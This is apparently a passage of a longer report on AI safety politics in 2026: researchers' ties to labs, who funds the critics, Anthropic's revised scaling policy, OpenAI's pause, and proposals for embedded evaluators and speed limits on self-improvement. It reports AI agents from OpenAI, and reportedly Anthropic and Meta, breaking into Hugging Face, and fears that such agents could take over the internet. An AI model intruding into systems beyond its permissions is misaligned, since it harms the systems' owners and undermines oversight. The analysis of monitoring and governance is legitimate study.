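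Christiano thought the better argument against his side was that people who cared about safety had helped to train large language models at all. Amodei led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, and several future founders of Anthropic wrote the 2020 paper showing that models improve predictably with more data and computing power. Other companies probably would have built such models eventually, but it isn't obvious that they would have done so soon, since Google had the underlying invention and was in no hurry. The common-effect claim is strongest for a few dozen people at OpenAI before 2021, and much weaker for someone who tests models for dangerous abilities today.

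### Taking a job at Anthropic

Safety researchers often argue about whether to work for frontier AI companies. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith moved to Anthropic in November 2025, after nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, to help design the document that describes how its model Claude should behave. He published the objections to his decision along with his replies.

- Anthropic may do more harm than good by intensifying the race. He thinks it does more good on balance, but he is less sure than he would like to be, and he believes that people can do good work inside a harmful institution.
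- People who want to restrain AI should work from outside. He agrees that restraint is extremely important, but says a pause only buys time for research on making AI safe, and someone has to do that research. Companies can also share evidence of danger and support regulation.
- Anthropic is already absorbing too much of the field's talent. He accepts this as a real cost and is going anyway.
- Employees can't speak freely. He negotiated terms under which Anthropic approves only what he writes about his own work there, and he says that finding he can't do the public writing he wants would be a strong reason to leave.
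- A salary and shares will change his opinions. He has already published his views, and he plans to live in such a way that he can afford to quit and to see the shares fall.
- His presence will suggest that he endorses the company. That is partly why he wrote the essay.

Elsewhere in the essay, Carlsmith puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks Anthropic might play an important part in that. He believes no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser and better-coordinated world would not let any of them, Anthropic included, try. He doesn't think Anthropic should shut down on its own now, though he can imagine a time when it should drop out of the race.

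Carlsmith therefore rejects the common goal while drawing a salary from a company that pursues it. His move from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic makes him look like a perfect example of the fusion Gebru describes, but his views on building superintelligence are almost the opposite of what that career suggests. His answer about money is the least convincing of the six, because people rarely notice their opinions drifting towards their interests, and having published earlier views only helps if someone checks whether they have changed.

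Others defend such jobs by arguing that if everyone who worries about AI refuses to work on it, only people who don't worry will be left to build it, and the delay gained will be short. The strength of this argument depends on how long the delay would be and how people would use it. Someone who thinks alignment needs a few more years will value even six months highly. Yudkowsky thinks it needs decades, so in his view neither the delay nor careful engineers are enough without a ban.

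A commenter asked Carlsmith whether investors would replace Amodei if he tried to leave the race. As the commenter understood it, the trust that Christiano once served on controlled three of Anthropic's five board seats in late 2024, but a large enough majority of shareholders might be able to change the trust's rules first. The commenter was willing to bet that Tallinn would vote against such a change. Anthropic has since listed its shares, and most of its new owners presumably have no personal ties to safety researchers such as Yudkowsky.

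### Who pays the critics

Two of the largest sources of AI safety funding outside the companies are tied to Anthropic's first investors. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, had directed more than $4 billion to all its causes by June of that year, according to a copy of Wikipedia's *Open Philanthropy* article. Tallinn gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recently provided matching money for MIRI. According to Longterm Wiki, the fund's 2025 round was $34.33 million and about 86 per cent of Tallinn's giving goes to AI safety. Both figures are rough because software writes much of that site.

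The Future of Life Institute is in a different position because of a gift from Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The gift makes the institute independent enough to antagonize every AI company and still pay its staff. Jaiswal lists the donation under the heading "The Future of Life's $665 million TESCREAL donation", a label that reflects how Gebru's institute views the recipient.

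A critic's independence is at risk when speaking out would mean losing money they couldn't get elsewhere. OpenAI's old exit agreements are the clearest case. Evaluators who need a company's permission to test its models face a milder version of this pressure. Tallinn's grants look harmless by this standard. He invested in Anthropic, yet he backs MIRI, which wants governments to halt the company's main business, and he helped found the institute that gave it a D+ on existential safety.

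Funders have more influence over which questions researchers ask. Gebru told the Truthdig audience that ten years earlier she could avoid the people who worried about superintelligence, but that they had since moved to the forefront of the field's funding. She said researchers now had to deal with them or accept their ideas because they supplied the money, and she felt they were preventing her from doing her job. This can happen without anyone being bribed or silenced. For example, a student who would happily have studied biased hiring software might take a well-paid alignment fellowship instead.

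The ties may get stronger, because Tallinn's stated policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. Longterm Wiki valued his Anthropic stake at between $2 billion and $6 billion. If he keeps to the policy, a higher Anthropic share price will mean more money for the groups that want to stop the company.

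## What lab leaders have said and done about slowing down

In 2026 Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both said that the AI industry should slow down, a demand that for years had come mainly from their critics. Whether this brings them closer to safety researchers depends on what they promised, whether they kept those promises, and what they want other companies and governments to do.

### Why the leaders say they build AI

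Amodei has explained his reasons at the greatest length. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, and that building it too fast would be reckless.

His case for Anthropic is that a careful company can make its competitors more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls this a "Race to the Top". When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. Some evidence supports the theory. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of Anthropic publishing its own in 2023.

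Amodei admits that the theory works best for the company in front, and that being in front also speeds up everyone else. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad tradeoff because Anthropic draws other companies into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better safety, and because even its own safety standards are woefully inadequate.

Amodei also thinks delaying AI would mean more deaths. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. This is a reason to keep any delay short. But he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, so he evidently accepts some delay.

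Amodei's concern about China limits how much delay he will accept. He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If that is right, the United States couldn't take one or two extra years alone without losing its lead. Amodei therefore also wants to hold China back by restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to it, and by better protecting American models against theft and copying, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Zvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says, which would leave more room to slow down.

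Altman puts more weight on competition itself. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that he and Greg Brockman wrote in a company blog post that competition encourages innovation, gives users more choice and keeps power from collecting in one organisation. They want many companies to succeed rather than one to win a race. They also mention medical research and national security. Competition does stop one company from controlling everything, but every lab leader also blames it for their inability to slow down alone.

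### Anthropic gives up a promise

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to apply stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, the company would pause development and deployment, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that promise. It separates what Anthropic will do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than "hard commitments", and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts review the reports in some circumstances.

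Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

1. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer say that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either.
2. The US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, so the company couldn't count on new rules.
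3. One company might not be able to meet the strictest requirements. The think tank RAND had concluded that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

Holden Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic the year before, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected it to upset people who thought the company had been "binding ourselves to the mast". He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, which had always included a warning that the company might withdraw key promises if other developers made no similar ones. He was right, but this made those promises weakest in a close race, when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

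In June, Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads Anthropic's research institute, called for a mechanism that would let developers and governments slow or briefly pause frontier AI together (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic had already given up its promise to stop alone. Amodei was impatient with how long such a mechanism might take, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a whole day to say hello.

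### OpenAI's pause and Amodei's three steps

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic and Meta admitted similar break-ins by their own models. Afterwards, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote more bluntly than either chief executive had, saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) reports that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the companies agreed on shared safety standards.

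In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, at what it called a "real competitive cost". On 28 September it also halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Accepting a competitive disadvantage suggests that OpenAI wanted to do more than sound careful. But OpenAI alone decided when the pause began and what it covered, and by late November it had released new versions of Astra and of a second model, Sol.

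Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face also worried him. He feared that a more capable swarm of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. He proposed three steps:

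1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult without government help.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

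Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, but the other two depend on other companies and on governments. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He still thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A signer of the pause letter could answer that the extra time was also for writing laws and setting up audits, neither of which required better models.

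Altman replied the same day that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would also let in independent evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and reposted his own 2023 warning, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan and that Musk proposed no policy. His company xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its work.

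### The White House accord

On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). This pledge resembles Amodei's first step. It doesn't require the companies to slow down, since they can be audited at any pace of development.

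After the accord, Anthropic remarked that "you can't do safety from second place". Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that OpenAI had subpoenaed, later included the remark in a list of things the company had done that didn't fit its talk of caution. Zvi reprinted the list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei contradicts the remark in a footnote to his own essay, where he says that the Race to the Top still works for a company that isn't leading, just less powerfully. If he's right, Anthropic could fall a little behind without giving up the reason it exists.

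### Whether Anthropic kept its word

Anthropic kept its promise on evaluators fairly quickly. By 15 October it had given six people from METR company laptops, office space and access to internal tools much like those its own risk teams use. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without the company's approval, though Anthropic may remove customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model design. METR can say publicly whether any removal was justified.

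Outsiders disagreed about how much six people can do. The security specialist Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He thought they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents and that their findings would be worth about as much as a pilot study. Zvi complained that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had given the full access they promised, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect.

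In an earlier project, separate from the new evaluators' work, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The study ran from mid-August to late October and used internal data and staff interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts by saying that the details would show other developers how to go faster, but he accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. His reason is plausible, but a company that cared only about its lead would have removed the same evidence, because the details would also help its competitors.

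METR could still publish its main estimate. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and had made as much benchmark progress in one year as in the two years to October 2025. METR's staff disagreed about some of the details. The data show how fast Anthropic was moving when Amodei gave his word in his first essay, but they cover only about six weeks after the essay, so they don't show that he broke his word.

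METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. That autumn, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

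Anthropic's customers saw no sign of a slowdown before the company went public. On 9 November it released new versions of its two most advanced models, up to 30 per cent faster and 20 per cent cheaper than the previous ones. Ten days later its shares began trading, after an offering that raised $81 billion. Amodei used the occasion to promise that Anthropic would not give in to commercial or political pressure, according to Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026).

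On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January, by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. It would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by then. Anthropic had also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters for dangerous requests improved, and it was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that no security incident had caused the delay. A security incident had caused OpenAI's pause in September.

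Six weeks is a real sacrifice when competitors are a few months apart, but it looks smaller in light of METR's estimate. Even if the delay had stopped all progress at Anthropic for six weeks, a company working at twice its old speed for the other 46 weeks of the year would still get about 1.8 times as much done as the year before. The delay stopped only pretraining, so its effect is probably smaller.

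### Two proposals on one day

Amodei announced the delay in his second essay, in which he asks Congress to pass a law. Companies would have to assess the risks of new models and accept embedded evaluators, and government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models. The authorities could block a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Amodei also wants to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement by making companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to develop the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days, with an exception for safety research.

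The limit would slow development only a little now, but much more if AI took over the research. If a company needed 120 days to build a new model with the help of the last one, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 12 per cent, to 134 days. If automation cut the work to 10 days, a 90-day wait would make the cycle 100 days, ten times as long. These figures are invented, and the real delay would be shorter because people and older models could keep working during the wait. But they illustrate why Amodei can call for a speed limit without slowing his company much this year.

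Altman and Brockman published their own proposal a few hours later. They want developers to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may surpass people, and to raise those limits as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. The first threshold would concern whether people can still monitor what the models do.

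OpenAI proposes to measure progress partly by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. Take a text of N pieces and let p be the probability that the model gave to each piece that actually came next. Then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of ln p over all N pieces).

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives each a half has a perplexity of 2. The result depends on the text and how the company divides it into pieces. Pachocki has admitted that the figures are hard to compare between labs and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's numbers, which come from its internal code, and that OpenAI hasn't said where the first limit should be,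 who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

Google, meanwhile, kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four new Gemini models between mid-October and 18 November, and quotes a Google manager who said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Signing the accord evidently didn't commit Google to Anthropic's pace.

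### Who would stop, and who would make them

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July wanted "the option to buy time". Amodei adopted their phrase in September, and by November Altman was asking for limits too. The terms of these demands still differ a lot.

| | Employees, July 2026 | Amodei, November 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must stop | Nobody yet | Frontier companies that fall short of the law | Developers who join an agreement | Every company and government |
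| What they must stop | Nothing; they ask for the tools to slow down | Using a much more capable model to build its successor; training or deploying models without matching safety | Crossing an agreed capability threshold | Progress towards smarter-than-human AI |
| How long | Undecided | 60 to 90 days, or until safety catches up | Until they show enough safeguards | No end date, possibly decades |
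| Condition for going on | Not stated | Passing tests and audits | Enough safeguards, starting with whether people can monitor the models | People know how to make such systems safe |
| Who enforces it | Not stated; the US government would support an international effort | Government agencies or licensed testers | Not stated | Governments, under a treaty |

Amodei and MIRI differ mainly on what should happen when nobody is sure whether it is safe to continue. Amodei's law would let companies keep training ever more capable models unless a test or an evaluator found a problem, while MIRI's treaty would make them stop until someone had shown that continuing was safe. OpenAI's proposal is closer to MIRI's on this point, at least on paper, because developers would have to demonstrate their safeguards before crossing a threshold. But MIRI wants governments to decide, and OpenAI doesn't say who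 would.

OpenAI's leaders also said they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that makes humanity lose control of its future, and that every frontier lab should make the same commitment. Nobody at MIRI would object to that, but they think present methods would certainly lead to that loss of control, while OpenAI thinks it can find methods that don't. So they disagree more about facts than about values. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi traces many of the disagreements about pacing to different guesses about how fast AI will advance if nobody intervenes.

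Altman's condition about human abilities also resembles an idea from Yudkowsky and Soares, who want enhanced humans to work on alignment before anyone builds a superintelligence. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman writes that the limits can rise "as human capabilities grow", but he doesn't say whether he means better education, better tools or altered brains.

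Amodei's position on a full stop is less clear. In November he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states mustn't get there first, the benefits are great, and people can build AI safely. The first reason would no longer apply if China stopped too. In September he had discussed a pause coordinated between countries, though he thought it would be hard to achieve soon. Zvi would like him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone. Zvi guesses that Amodei would still say no, which would mean his real reason to continue is confidence in safe AI rather than fear of competitors. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, but he doesn't say what evidence would convince him.

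### Did the researchers persuade them?

The timing suggests safety researchers and other staff had some influence. Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September, and Amodei's first essay came out four days later. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, reports that Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier, saying the companies were "underinvesting in safety". So of the three Anthropic safety researchers who publicly backed Coxon, only Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks were still there. Altman said pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI in recent weeks, but he didn't say who had raised it.

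But Amodei can hardly have planned a change of policy in four days, and Anthropic had been asking for a way to slow down since June. The researchers' findings probably mattered more than their protests. Amodei's alarming description of OpenAI's agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" links to METR's investigation, without which he would have had to rely on a competitor's account of its own accident.

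It is also possible that the leaders had been worried all along. Amodei was working on the risks of AI by 2016, and in 2023 he told the Senate that AI needed regulation and signed the extinction statement. He says that what changed in 2026 was how fast AI was improving and how much researchers could learn from the models. That fits his record except for February, when he was no less worried but his company withdrew a promise because its competitors hadn't made one. His worry seems to have stayed steady, while his willingness to act on it depended on what other companies did. Altman admits to a bigger change. He wrote that limits were "not a natural position for me" and that he loves technological acceleration, "but I love people more". Musk has warned about AI for years, and he founded xAI during that time.

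Industry critics see self-interest. In Freedom Bunker's account, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, made much the same complaint as Arthur Mensch of Mistral, that such rules shut out smaller competitors. A draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress gave the charge of self-interest some support. According to Calvin, it would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. By the end of November, however, Amodei was proposing terms worse for Anthropic than those in the draft. He wrote that a federal law should set a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits.

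The cynics had a better argument in Anthropic's share price, which rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If investors had seen the delay as a serious loss, the price should have fallen. One day's trading is weak evidence, though, because other news may have moved the price. The market had dropped so sharply earlier in November that President Trump stepped in to bring back Nvidia's chief executive, so the shares may have been recovering.

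Self-interest explains the terms of the proposals better than it explains the pauses. OpenAI wants companies to set the limits and proposes its own measure for them, and Amodei's speed limit would hardly affect anyone's work today. But OpenAI did stop training its best models, and Anthropic delayed its next model just after taking first place on the best-known ranking. Amodei has left open the option of extending that delay in January. Doing so while Google keeps releasing models would be a much bigger sacrifice than the first six weeks.
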